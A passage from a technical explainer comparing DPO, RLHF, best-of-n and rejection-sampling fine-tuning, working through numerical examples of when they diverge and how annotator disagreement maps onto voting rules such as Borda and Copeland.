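The policy in the Best–Worst row has the highest reward, but it has moved four times as far from the reference policy as RLHF's, and the KL penalty outweighs the gain in reward.

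A β of 10 is far larger than the 0.1 common in practice, and the paper's general theory relies on a large β. In this example, though, the failure gets worse as β shrinks. At β = 0.1, a model trained with DPO mostly on Middle–Worst pairs writes Middle almost every time, for a reward of 2.00, while one trained with RLHF writes Best almost every time, for a reward of 3.00.

RLHF does better here because its reward model is more flexible than the policy. If the reward model were also limited to scores of the form (s, −s, 0), it would learn s = 1 from the same comparisons, and reinforcement learning would produce the same θ as DPO, 0.1.

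Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair called AuxDPO, which adds a free correction to the implicit score of each response. The corrections may change the scores only in ways that would leave RLHF's solution unchanged. In the example, Middle and Best must get the same correction, while Worst can get any. The loss can then match all three true gaps at once, so the mix of comparisons no longer matters. Setting θ = −0.05 accounts for the gap between Middle and Best, and the corrections account for the rest. For a real dataset, the method trains two extra numbers per comparison and penalises corrections that break the constraint.

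AuxDPO improved on DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data in tests on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B. Each model was trained either on part of the test benchmark's own data or on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The tests measured how often the model gave the correct or preferred response a higher score than the alternative. The 8B model also generated answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Its accuracy was 25.4% before preference training, 27.1% after DPO on UltraFeedback and 39.3% after AuxDPO on the same data. When trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, it reached 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

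These gains are sizeable, but AuxDPO was compared only with DPO and two of its variants. Without an RLHF run, it is hard to tell whether AuxDPO helps by moving the policy towards RLHF's solution, as the theory predicts.

### Does equivalence depend on the reference model?

Yang and colleagues make a stronger claim. They argue that DPO and RLHF have the same objective only if RLHF's target policy is itself more likely to write the preferred response than the rejected one, for every pair in the data. Whether it is depends on the reference model, because

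log( π*(A)/π*(B) ) = log( π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) ) + ( r(A) − r(B) )/β.

If the reference model favours B strongly enough, the target policy will too.

A numerical example shows that this does not break the equivalence. Suppose the reference model writes B 100 times for every A, annotators prefer A 75% of the time, and β = 0.5. The annotators' odds of 3 to 1 are raised to the power 1/β = 2, so RLHF's target policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A by 9. It still writes B about 11 times for every A, which violates the condition. With unlimited data, 75% of the recorded comparisons favour A, and the DPO loss is lowest when the implicit score gap is log 3. This gap also multiplies the reference model's odds of A by 9, so DPO gives the same ratio of about 11 to 1 in favour of B.

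Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO "holds regardless of the sign" of the target policy's preference. They base their claim instead on the DPO loss, which keeps falling as the odds of A rise, so the optimal odds are infinite under DPO but finite under RLHF. But this happens only if A wins every recorded comparison, which is the problem of unanimous data again, and it happens equally when the reference model already favours A. Their proof that the methods diverge never uses the violated condition, and their proof that the methods otherwise agree requires data in which each response wins at least one comparison.

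The DPO loss rewards improvement over the reference model, so it can be low while the policy still favours the rejected response. When all the labels favour one response, training may also slow down before the policy comes to favour it. For example, if A is the preferred response, the reference model's log-odds of A over B are −47 and β is 0.1, the weight on the update falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.009 by the time the two responses are equally likely. A developer may well want the preferred response to end up more likely, but that is a reason to change the objective that RLHF and DPO share.

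Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs violate their condition for Llama 3 8B Instruct on a version of UltraFeedback, at β = 0.1. Two features of the measurement make this rate less alarming. First, the log-odds between two whole responses had a standard deviation of 47, and much of that spread may reflect length. If the order were close to random, the rate would be near 50%. Second, the average score correction was only 0.20, which at β = 0.1 means a score gap of 0.02. Under Bradley-Terry, that gap is a 50.5% preference, so either the pairs are almost ties or the scores are not on the Bradley-Terry scale.

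Their own method, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds a term to RLHF's objective that rewards the policy for favouring preferred responses. In the resulting loss, the implicit score gap has to clear a margin of

γ ( 1/π_ref(A) + 1/π_ref(B) ),

where γ sets the strength. Taken literally, this would be astronomically large for an answer of 200 tokens, so the experiments presumably used a rescaled version.

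CPO did slightly to moderately better than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks where a language model judges the answers. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 26.6% against 25.1%, and its Arena-Hard win rate was 32.6% against 28.9%, with 90% intervals of about two points either way. The gap was wider when the researchers deliberately made the reference model worse by training it on rejected responses. When they used 20% of the data for this, the length-adjusted win rate was 27.6% for CPO and 17.2% for DPO, as scored by a newer judge.

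Another test counts against the proposed explanation. If DPO's problem were that it accepts a policy that still favours the rejected response, resetting every negative reference log-odds to zero should fix much of it. A model trained that way scored 23.9%, against 34.0% for CPO under the same judge. CPO's margin may be useful, but apparently not only for the reason that motivated it.

### Which method fails less, and which needs less data

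Gopalan and colleagues' example is one case of a broader pattern. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the methods by the true average score minus the KL penalty, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation:

| | Reward model can express the true scores | Reward model cannot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy can express the target | Equal | DPO at least as good |
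| Policy cannot | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

If the reward model and the policy can express the same score gaps, the methods perform equally well, even when both models are inadequate. The table does not show which cell a real system belongs in. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters and its policy had 175 billion, but the reward model may not have been the weaker of the two, because its task was simpler.

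A reward model only has to score finished responses, whereas a policy has to choose each token based on what is likely to follow. Suppose the reference model begins with "The" or "A" equally often. After "The", half its continuations score 2 and half score 0. After "A", they all score 1. With β = 1, the value of opening with "The" is log((e² + 1)/2) ≈ 1.43, against 1 for "A", so the target policy should begin with "The" 61% of the time. The reward model only has to learn the scores 2, 0 and 1, but the policy also has to learn the 1.43, which depends on the reference model's probabilities as well as on what people like.

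Shi and colleagues checked the pattern with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), treating an existing harmlessness model's scores as the true ones. They compared RLHF with online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to fresh pairs from the current policy. RLHF did better when they froze half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true scores, but online DPO did better when they froze none of the policy and trained only the last part of the reward model. Both results fit the table, though they come from one small model and one safety dataset.

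With limited data, the comparison depends on how much each model has to learn. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika et al., 2024) studies scores and policies built from fixed lists of features. In Shi and colleagues' summary of the result, with n comparisons RLHF's error shrinks like √(d_R/n) and DPO's like d_P/n, where d_R and d_P are the numbers of features in the reward model and the policy. If both numbers are 1,000, then ignoring constants, 100 comparisons give RLHF an error of 3.2 and DPO an error of 10. With 100,000 comparisons, the errors are 0.1 and 0.01. Nika and colleagues expect RLHF to have the smaller error for large language models. They also find that if the reward model cannot express the true scores, RLHF keeps an error that more data does not remove, while a suitable β can control DPO's.

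Shi and colleagues argue that DPO can need more data even when the reward model and the policy have the same number of features, d. Suppose only k of the features affect what people prefer. A reward model can use this to reach an error of order k log d / n. The policy also has to learn how the reference model tends to continue a text, which can involve all the features, so its error is at least of order d/n. With d = 1,000 and k = 50, d/n is roughly three times k log d / n.

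The proof covers responses of two tokens and a fitting procedure that searches for the few features that matter. For a procedure that needs less computation, the bound is √(k log d / n), which shrinks more slowly than d/n and so doesn't establish an advantage when n is large. The experiments are more direct evidence. With between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, an ordinary reward model ranked responses better than DPO's implicit scores did, and its lead grew as the number of comparisons fell.

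This doesn't fully explain why reinforcement learning should help when the reward model and the policy have the same architecture and learn from the same comparisons. Neither fitting a reward model nor sampling from the policy can add information about what people prefer. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a reward model and training directly on the comparisons produce the same policies. They then compared online and offline training on summaries of Reddit posts, using the DPO loss for both. In the online arm, the model generated 25 summaries per post, a reward model trained on the original human comparisons ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new training pair.

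With GPT-4o as the judge, summaries from a 1.4-billion-parameter model beat human-written ones 49.7% of the time after ordinary DPO and 56.1% of the time after the same number of training steps of online DPO. A second pass of ordinary DPO raised its win rate to only 52.2%. At 2.8 billion parameters, the win rates were 54.9% for ordinary DPO and 60.8% for online DPO.

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. A simple reward model can then fit the comparisons well, and reinforcement learning searches only the policies that are best for some simple reward model. DPO searches all policies, including many that fit the same comparisons but write worse summaries. They also found evidence against other explanations, such as better control of the distance from the reference model, but say they cannot conclusively rule these out. A different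 assumption about annotators cannot explain the difference, because both methods fitted Bradley-Terry to the same human choices.

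## What does rejection-sampling fine-tuning assume?

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning assumes that the scores rank the responses to each prompt correctly. It ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so it doesn't need RLHF and DPO's assumption that how often people choose one response over another measures how much more they value it. This also means it treats a narrow preference the same as an overwhelming one.

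### The best-of-n distribution

Fine-tuning on the winners from many prompts trains the model to imitate best-of-n sampling, so the target policy is the distribution of responses that best-of-n would return. To derive it, let Q(y) be the reward quantile of response y, meaning the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher than y. Assume for now that no two responses tie and that each one is very unlikely by itself. A single draw from the reference model then lands at or below quantile q with probability q. The best of n draws lands there only if all n do, which has probability q^n. The slope of q^n is n q^(n−1), and best-of-n changes the probability of each response by this factor:

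π_n(y) = n Q(y)^(n−1) π_ref(y).

With n = 4, a response at the median becomes half as likely, one at the 90th percentile becomes 2.9 times as likely, and the best becomes 4 times as likely. No response can become more than n times as likely, whereas RLHF's exponential target policy has no such limit.

Real responses are discrete and can repeat. For that case, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact form

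π_n(y) = Q(y)^n − Q⁻(y)^n,

where Q⁻(y) is the share of responses that score strictly lower than y. If the reference model writes three responses equally often, best-of-4 returns the top one 80% of the time, the middle one 19% and the bottom one 1%. It makes no difference whether the scores are 2, 1 and 0 or 10, 1 and 0, although the same change transformed RLHF's target policy in the earlier example.

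Applying any increasing function to the scores leaves every quantile, and therefore the target policy, unchanged, even if the function differs from prompt to prompt. So choice sharpness, which alters RLHF's target, has no effect on the target of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, even if annotators are more reliable on some prompts than on others.

### Win rate and distance from the reference model

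The same quantiles give the win rate against the reference model. Suppose we draw n + 1 responses from the reference model, and best-of-n chooses from n of them while the remaining one is its opponent. The highest-scored response is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n+1). The KL divergence is the average of log(n Q^(n−1)) over the responses that best-of-n returns. The average of log Q over those responses is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n.

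| n | Win rate, n/(n+1) | KL divergence in nats, log n − (n−1)/n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 |
| 8 | 88.9% | 1.20 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 |

These values are exact under the assumptions above (no ties, and no single response with a noticeable probability). Beirami and colleagues prove that for real models both formulas are only upper bounds, though many papers have used the KL formula as if it always held. If no response has a probability above δ, the KL formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ and the win rate formula by at most (n−1)δ/2. With n = 8 and δ = 0.0001, these limits are 0.011 nats and 0.035 percentage points. The error is larger for prompts with few plausible answers, such as "What is the capital of France?". With only two equally likely responses, the KL divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats or the win rate 75%, counting a tie as half a win.

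A "win" here means a higher score. How often a person would prefer the winner is a different quantity, as the next example shows.

### Two prompts

Suppose one prompt asks for a birthday toast and another asks whether bleach and ammonia are safe to mix. For each prompt, the reference model writes one of two responses with equal probability. Annotators prefer the better toast 54% of the time and the better safety answer 95% of the time. A reward model has learned both preferences perfectly.

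With β = 1, RLHF's target policy reproduces these percentages. Best-of-4 returns the worse response only when all four draws are that response, which happens one time in 16.

| Prompt | Annotators who prefer the better response | RLHF (β = 1) writes it | Best-of-4 writes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toast | 54% | 54% | 94% |
| Bleach | 95% | 95% | 94% |

RLHF shifts the output distribution most where the preference is clear, while best-of-n shifts it equally on both prompts. The shift under RLHF is 0.003 nats on the toast prompt and 0.49 nats on the bleach prompt, compared with 0.46 nats on each under best-of-4. No β makes the two methods agree on both prompts. To write the better toast 94% of the time, as best-of-4 does, RLHF would need a β of about 0.06, and its odds of giving the better bleach answer would then exceed 10^21 to 1.

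Whether equal treatment is a fault depends on why people split on the toasts. If one toast is much better and most annotators were too hurried to notice, RLHF treats their carelessness as near-indifference, and best-of-4 corrects for it. But if the toasts are about equally good, best-of-4 has nearly eliminated one of them for very little gain. People would prefer its toasts to the reference model's only 52% of the time, against 70% for its bleach answers. Its win rate with people averages 60.7% over the two prompts, while RLHF's averages 60.2% with little more than half the KL divergence.

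A reward model is also most likely to get a preference backwards when the preference is narrow. A single annotator would put the toasts in the wrong order 46% of the time and the bleach answers 5% of the time. If the reward model reversed the toasts by a small margin, RLHF would still write each about half the time, but best-of-4 would write the worse one 94% of the time. Dong and colleagues suggest that ranking makes their method more robust to noise in the reward. That is plausible for noise that stretches or shifts the scores, but not for noise that changes which response scores highest.

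### Best-of-n as RLHF with a different reward

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, show that best-of-n sampling solves an ordinary RLHF problem. The factor Q^(n−1) equals exp((n−1) log Q), which has the form exp(r/β) with

r(y) = log Q(y) and β = 1/(n−1).

(Repeated responses add a small correction to r.) The number of samples therefore sets the equivalent KL strength, with best-of-4 corresponding to β = 1/3 and best-of-8 to β = 1/7. Because of the logarithm, best-of-n works mainly by avoiding bad responses. With n = 4, moving from the 10th to the 20th percentile multiplies a response's weight by 8, while moving from the 80th to the 90th multiplies it by only 1.4. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this shape and the invariance to scale make flaws in a reward model harder to exploit. A later section covers experiments on over-optimisation.

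*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) finds the policy with the highest possible win rate at each KL divergence from the reference model. This policy weights the reference model by exp(c Q(y)), where the constant c sets the divergence. Best-of-n comes very close to the same win rate. At n = 2, it wins 66.7% of the time, compared with about 67.6% for the best possible policy, and the difference shrinks as n grows.

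Gui and colleagues choose win rate as the goal instead of average reward because, as described earlier, comparisons don't fix the size of rewards. But win rate assumes that every win counts the same, and they acknowledge that it is the wrong goal where a large win should count for more than a small one. Their result also assumes that people's choices have no noise, since it defines the preferred response as the one with the higher reward. It does not show that best-of-n is nearly optimal when people are the judges and their preferences are stronger on some prompts than on others. In the example above, best-of-4 needed almost twice RLHF's KL divergence for half a percentage point.

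In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) treat the choice of reward as a design decision that depends on how the model will be used. They replace each response's score with Q, its quantile among the reference model's responses (the "calibrated reward"), then apply a function to Q and run ordinary reinforcement learning on the result. Using Q itself gives Gui and colleagues' optimal policy, and using log Q gives the best-of-n target. If the developer will later show users the best of four responses, the trained model's weaker responses rarely matter, so a steep function such as exp(10Q) is used to reward the highest-scoring responses. If an attacker will try a prompt many times and keep the most harmful answer, −exp(−10Q) is used to penalise the lowest-scoring responses.

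The quantile estimates came from 100 responses per prompt, sampled from a version of PaLM 2. By the paper's error bound, all the estimates for a prompt are within about 14 percentage points of the true values with 95% probability. A plot of raw scores against ranks for ten prompts from a helpfulness dataset showed that the relation differed from prompt to prompt. Plain RLHF would therefore optimize more strongly for some prompts than for others. The plot can't show whether that is an error, because people may care more about some prompts than others.

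Reinforcement learning with the plain quantile as the reward gave a better win rate for a given KL divergence than using the raw reward, BOND or BoNBoN on helpfulness and harmlessness, and matched the best methods on summarisation. The exponential functions raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summaries over the best alternative, and the worst-case win rate on harmlessness by up to 5%. A larger reward model, which agreed with human choices about 77% of the time, judged the responses. These results show that a developer can discard the sizes of the scores without losing win rate. But win rate also ignores sizes, so the test could not detect a loss on the few prompts where the difference matters a great deal.

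### From winners to a trained model

With unlimited data, fine-tuning on the winners produces exactly π_n, but in practice the result often falls far short. Gui and colleagues fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the best of eight responses to prompts from a dialogue dataset and a summarisation dataset. A public reward model ranked the samples and scored the results. Plain fine-tuning on the winners improved only marginally on the reference model.

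Dong and colleagues' results for RAFT support the same conclusion. Sampling eight responses from their starting model and keeping the best gave an average reward of 2.48. After 15 to 18 rounds of fine-tuning on responses chosen this way, the model's single responses averaged 2.14, up from 0.77 but still below the best-of-8 average before training. The test conditions for the 2.48 and 2.14 figures may differ somewhat.

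One reason is that the method discards the losing samples. The model learns from the winning response but gets no direct evidence about which features made it win. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with a 770-million-parameter model, a language-model judge preferred the model's Reddit summaries to the reference text 54% of the time after a RAFT-style round. The figure was 69% when they instead had the reward model label pairs of samples from the same starting model and trained on those pairs with the DPO loss. On dialogue, the figures were 25% for the RAFT-style round and 40% for DPO.

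Gui and colleagues' own method, BoNBoN, keeps the worst of the n samples as well as the best. It adds a second loss, which pushes the log-odds of the best response over the worst to rise by

(n−1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)),

the average rise under the best-of-n target. For n = 8 this is about 18. The number depends only on n, so it is the same whether annotators found the choice easy or hard. Used alone, this loss allows the same likelihood displacement as DPO, and the probability tended to move to very long responses. Keeping the plain fine-tuning loss alongside it prevents this.

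BoNBoN reached higher win rates than DPO for a given change in response length. When DPO, or its variant IPO, was tuned to win about as often as BoNBoN, responses became nearly twice as long, while best-of-n sampling hardly changed their length. This difference in length did not show up in the estimated KL divergence. Changing length less is an advantage if length has nothing to do with what people want. However, the same reward model labeled the training data and judged the responses, so the experiment measures how efficiently each method follows a given ranking, not whether people would like the results.

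BOND addresses another weakness of training on winners. The plain fine-tuning loss heavily penalises the model for missing responses that best-of-n would return, but it only indirectly penalises responses that best-of-n would almost never return. Sessa and colleagues therefore add a term, computed on the model's own samples, that lowers the probability of responses with low reward quantiles. On news summaries with n = 8, using both terms brought the model closer to the best-of-n distribution and gave clearly higher reward quantiles than training on winners alone.

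### Repeated rounds

Repeating best-of-n selection compounds its effect. If a model has learned to imitate best-of-4 exactly, the best of four of its samples is equivalent to the best of 16 from the original model. After M rounds of best-of-n, the target is best-of-n^M, provided the reward model's ranking stays the same. Sessa and colleagues use this by running many rounds with n = 2, so they don't have to choose a large n in advance.

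For the birthday toast, a second round of best-of-4 would reduce the frequency of the worse response from one in 16 to one in 65,536, even though 46% of people prefer it. Fifteen perfect rounds of best-of-8 would amount to choosing the best of 35 trillion samples. The reward figures show that the RAFT runs fell far short of this, because each round of fine-tuning captures only part of the selection. The strength of the method therefore depends on how well the fine-tuning works as well as on n, so developers can't determine it from their settings as they can with β.

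Repeated selection, taken to its limit, produces a policy that always writes the top-scored response. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) object to this goal in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* because the response that maximises a safety reward is often a refusal to answer. They instead keep the KL penalty in the objective and use several steps of rejection sampling to approach that objective's solution.

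### Winning by luck

Keeping only the winners also discards information about how often the same kind of response loses. In the earlier example of a question about a dose of medicine, the right dose scores 2.2, pointing to the leaflet scores 0 and a tenfold overdose scores −2.2. Suppose the model names a dose in two thirds of its answers and is right 40% of the time when it does. Naming a dose then has an average score of −0.44, worse than pointing to the leaflet. But in a batch of four, one correct dose is enough to win. The winners are the right dose 71% of the time, the leaflet 26% and the overdose 3%, so 74% of the training examples name a dose.

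If the model can learn these particular doses, there is no problem. But on new medicines, it may be able to learn only to name a dose, without getting any better at picking the right one. Fine-tuning on the winners would then raise its rate of guessing from 67% to 74%. Under the same restriction, RLHF with β = 1 would lower it to 56%, because reinforcement learning averages over the wrong guesses too. That average does, however, rely on score sizes that comparisons can't justify.

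*Beyond Human Data* and similar work avoid some of this by checking answers automatically, but an answer can still be correct by luck. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) describes this problem in training groups of language-model agents with ReST, where a single successful run may not reflect a generally effective policy. It first looks for sequences of actions, such as searching before answering, that reliably lead to good rewards, and then selects the best run that follows such a sequence, so the selection again depends partly on average reward.

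### How score sizes come back

The ranking usually comes from a Bradley-Terry reward model, so that model's errors can still change the target. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 99% of the time. A majority prefers A to each alternative, but a reward model fitted equally to all three pairs ranks B first, because B's large margin over C outweighs its small loss to A. Without the B–C comparisons, the model would have ranked A first. Best-of-n uses only the order of the fitted scores, but that order already depends on the sizes of the majorities.

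Score sizes matter again most directly when a method uses a fixed threshold, as in ReST. For the two prompts above, a reward model centred on zero would score the toasts 0.08 and −0.08, and the bleach answers 1.47 and −1.47. With a threshold of 0.5, the better bleach answer enters the training set and neither toast does. Adding 1 to both toast scores wouldn't change any prediction about annotators, but both toasts would then enter. The threshold therefore determines which prompts the model trains on as well as which responses.

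A cut-off at a fixed quantile of each prompt's responses avoids this. Accepting the top quarter, for example, takes four draws on average. By Beirami and colleagues' formulas, this cut-off wins 87.5% of the time with a KL divergence of 1.39 nats. Best-of-4 also takes four draws and wins 80% of the time, but its divergence is only 0.64 nats. At a divergence of 1.39 nats, best-of-n would win about 91% of the time, because it still favours better responses within the top quarter.

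RAFT's optional KL penalty also makes selection depend on the scale of the scores, so doubling every score can change which sample is selected. In Dong and colleagues' tests with eight samples, raising the penalty's weight, β, from 0 to 0.1 lowered the final reward from 2.14 to 2.03.

The same happens when developers combine several scores. If one response scores 0.9 for warmth and 0.3 for practical help, and another scores 0.55 on both, the first has the higher sum but the second has the higher minimum. In *MINT*, Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) select by the minimum. They sampled eight replies at each turn of emotional-support conversations and trained with DPO to prefer the reply whose lower score was highest over the one whose lower score was lowest. The average lower score rose from 0.37 in the supervised model to 0.64, as measured by the same language model that had scored the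 training replies. Selecting by the minimum still assumes that 0.5 for warmth is comparable with 0.5 for practical help, which ranking replies on each criterion separately cannot establish.

Statistical rejection sampling is designed to use the sizes of the scores, through the acceptance rule given earlier. With β = 1, it would accept every better toast and 85% of the worse ones, and every better bleach answer but only 5% of the worse ones. The accepted responses would split 54 to 46 for the toasts and 95 to 5 for the bleach answers, the same splits as in RLHF's target policy. Sampling and filtering can therefore preserve the strength of a preference, which is lost when only the highest-scoring response is kept.

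Liu and colleagues used this procedure to choose 8 of 64 sampled summaries for making training pairs. A language-model judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the reference text 71.9% of the time, compared with 68.5% when the pairs came from eight ordinary samples and 68.8% when they came from all 64. In a separate test, human raters choosing among three systems preferred the version with statistical rejection sampling for 48% of summaries, ordinary DPO for 21% and the version with ordinary samples for 10%.

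The experiments also varied β in the acceptance rule. A value of 0.5 gave a higher win rate than 0.05, 5 or 0, the last of which keeps only the top-scored candidates. This might be because the sizes of the scores carry useful information. The advantage over β = 0 might also arise because all eight candidates at that setting come from the top of the same batch, so the paired responses are similar in quality and give the DPO loss less to learn from. Fine-tuning directly on the accepted responses, without pairs, would separate the two explanations.

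## What happens when people disagree with one another?

When many people supply the comparisons, a response's fitted score reflects how often it wins across everyone who judged it. A response can win most of its comparisons and still have a lower average value than the alternative, because the share of people who prefer it is a poor guide to how much each of them cares.

### Sixty people against forty

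Suppose 60% of annotators value response A above response B by 2, and the other 40% value B above A by 4. Each person chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, so people in the majority pick A 88% of the time and people in the minority pick it 2% of the time. Overall, A wins

0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.02 ≈ 54%

of the comparisons. But the average value of B is higher by 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.4.

The reward model learns only from the 54% preference for A, and scores A 0.14 higher than B. It would fit the same gap if every annotator were nearly indifferent, valuing A only 0.14 more than B. If the reference model writes A and B equally often and β = 0.1, RLHF's target policy writes A 81% of the time. If the scores were the annotators' true average values, it would write A 2% of the time.

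The minority loses because the logistic curve flattens out. Its members already pick B 98% of the time, so a stronger preference can hardly change their choices. Even if they valued B above A by 400, A would win 53% of all comparisons.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats disagreement between groups of annotators as a problem of hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. Here, that is the group each annotator belongs to. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

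Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic procedure can always rank responses by average value from comparisons of this kind, even with unlimited data. They also show that the fitted scores do rank responses by average value if people's values for each response vary around its average independently and in the same way for every response. That condition might hold for ordinary differences in taste, but it is less plausible when one response is controversial and the other is bland.

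### The Borda score

With more than two responses, the fitted scores follow a voting rule from the 18th century. The Borda score of a response is its chance of beating a randomly drawn competitor in the eyes of a randomly drawn annotator:

Borda(y) = average over z of P(y preferred to z).

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that Bradley-Terry fitting ranks responses by this number. They assume unlimited data, a reward model that can give each response any score, and pairs whose two members come independently from the same distribution. Raising r(y) slightly changes the loss in proportion to the difference between y's predicted win rate and its actual one. At the minimum this difference is zero for every response, so

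average over z of σ( r(y) − r(z) ) = Borda(y).

The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response y, so the response with the higher Borda score also has the higher fitted score.

How developers pair responses can make the order of the fitted scores differ from the order by share of comparisons won. If developers mostly match strong responses against other strong ones, a response can lose half its comparisons and still get a high score, because the fit accounts for the strength of its opponents.

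Borda scores favour responses that do well against many alternatives, which is why the reward model ranked B first in the earlier example. There, 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 99% prefer B to C, so B's Borda score is 69.5% and A's is 60%. Halpern and colleagues describe the usual argument for this rule, that it picks compromises few people object to, and the usual complaint, that it picks bland answers over distinctive ones.

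Two ordinary features of data collection can reverse this result. First, many developers collect several verdicts on each pair but train only on the majority verdict. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. A wins both of its contests, so it ranks first. Second, the sampled responses may include near-duplicates. If they include three paraphrases of A, and people are indifferent among all four versions, A's Borda score becomes 54% and B's becomes 51.8%. A then ranks first because the model that generated the candidates happened to write it more often, even though people's preferences are unchanged.

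Annotators who understand the Borda rule may also gain by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. For example, someone who wants A to win can lower the score of its closest rival, B, by claiming to prefer C to B. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive. Its main example is random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one randomly chosen person.

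### How much value can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average value users can lose. In their model, each user's value u(x) for a response x lies between 0 and 1, and the user prefers x to y with probability σ( s(u(x) − u(y)) ), where s is the choice sharpness. A method's distortion is the ratio, for the worst possible population, between the highest average value any permitted policy could achieve and the average value of the policy the method learns from unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that users might get, on average, only half the value they could have had.

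They suggest 4.6 as a plausible choice sharpness, which means a user picks a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time. At that sharpness, no method can guarantee a distortion below 2.34 if each user supplies one comparison. For example, suppose 19% of users value response a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 81% value a at 0 and everything else at 0.1. Every pair of responses splits the users almost exactly in half, so a can't be identified from the comparisons. With many responses to choose from, a method will almost always pick a different one, with an average value of 0.08 instead of 0.19.

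The general formula for this limit is

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)),

which is the slope of the logistic curve at zero divided by its average slope between zero and s. It measures how much more a faint preference counts, per unit of value, than the strongest possible one. The bounds for particular methods at s = 4.6 are:

| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward-model RLHF and DPO | Above 2.34, at most 5.5 | Can grow exponentially with s |
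| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |

Without a KL limit, RLHF trains the model to always give the response with the highest Borda score. For large s, RLHF's distortion is at least about s, roughly twice that of Nash learning (explained below).

A KL limit can make RLHF much worse, as a three-response version of a construction by Gölz and colleagues shows. Suppose 96% of users value a at 0.22, b at 0 and c at 1, while the other 4% value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. The average value is 0.21 for a and 0.04 for b. Suppose also that c appears in the comparisons 200 times as often as a or b, so that a and b are nearly always compared with c. Both usually lose, but b wins slightly more often (4.9% of the time against 4.6%) because its few supporters almost always choose it. The reward model therefore scores b above a, although users prefer a 70% of the time when the two are compared directly.

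This mistake does harm only when the policy can't freely write c. Suppose the reference model writes a and b about equally often and almost never writes c, and the KL limit of 0.69 nats keeps c rare. RLHF then moves nearly all the probability to b, and users get about a fifth of the value that a would have given them. At s = 10, a minority of one in 5,000 is enough if the comparisons are even more lopsided, and the value falls by a factor of about 500. If the two members of each pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit.

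These bounds also apply to DPO. Gölz and colleagues treat each prompt separately and let the policy be any distribution over responses. As explained earlier, RLHF and DPO reach the same policy under those conditions, even when the pooled comparisons do not follow Bradley-Terry.

Gölz and colleagues do not analyse rejection-sampling fine-tuning, but it also ranks responses by Borda score if it uses the same reward model. With a very large n and perfect imitation of the winners, the fine-tuned model would always write the response with the highest Borda score among those the reference model can produce. The upper limit of 5.5 should then apply, provided the reference model can produce every candidate. Even with n = 4, the model in the three-response example would write b about 94% of the time, the same share as with RLHF at an equal KL divergence. In the sixty–forty example it would also write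 A 94% of the time, because best-of-n ignores the size of the majority.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues including Haghtalab herself, traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the distribution of responses people compared and the distribution the reference model generates. When the two match, the distortion of RLHF with clipped rewards grows only in proportion to s, the best possible up to a constant factor. When they do not match, the distortion in a representative case is roughly proportional to s × B, where B limits how far apart the two distributions are on a logarithmic scale. On this account, developers have little reason to worry about the exponential bound if they collect comparisons of their own model's responses, but more reason if they reuse comparisons of another model's.

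Distortion is a ratio, so it also depends on where zero lies. If the majority in the sixty–forty example values A at 2 and B at 0, and the minority values A at 0 and B at 4, the average value is 1.2 for A and 1.6 for B, a ratio of 1.33. Adding 10 to every value changes nobody's choices but lowers the ratio to 1.04. How serious a distortion of 2.34 is therefore depends on what a value of zero stands for, which cannot be inferred from comparisons.

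### Majorities that go in a circle

A group can have cyclic preferences even if each member is consistent. Suppose 36% of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, another 33% rank them B, C, A, and the other 31% rank them C, A, B. Then 67% prefer A to B, 69% prefer B to C, and 64% prefer C to A. Giving each response a single score cannot reproduce this cycle.

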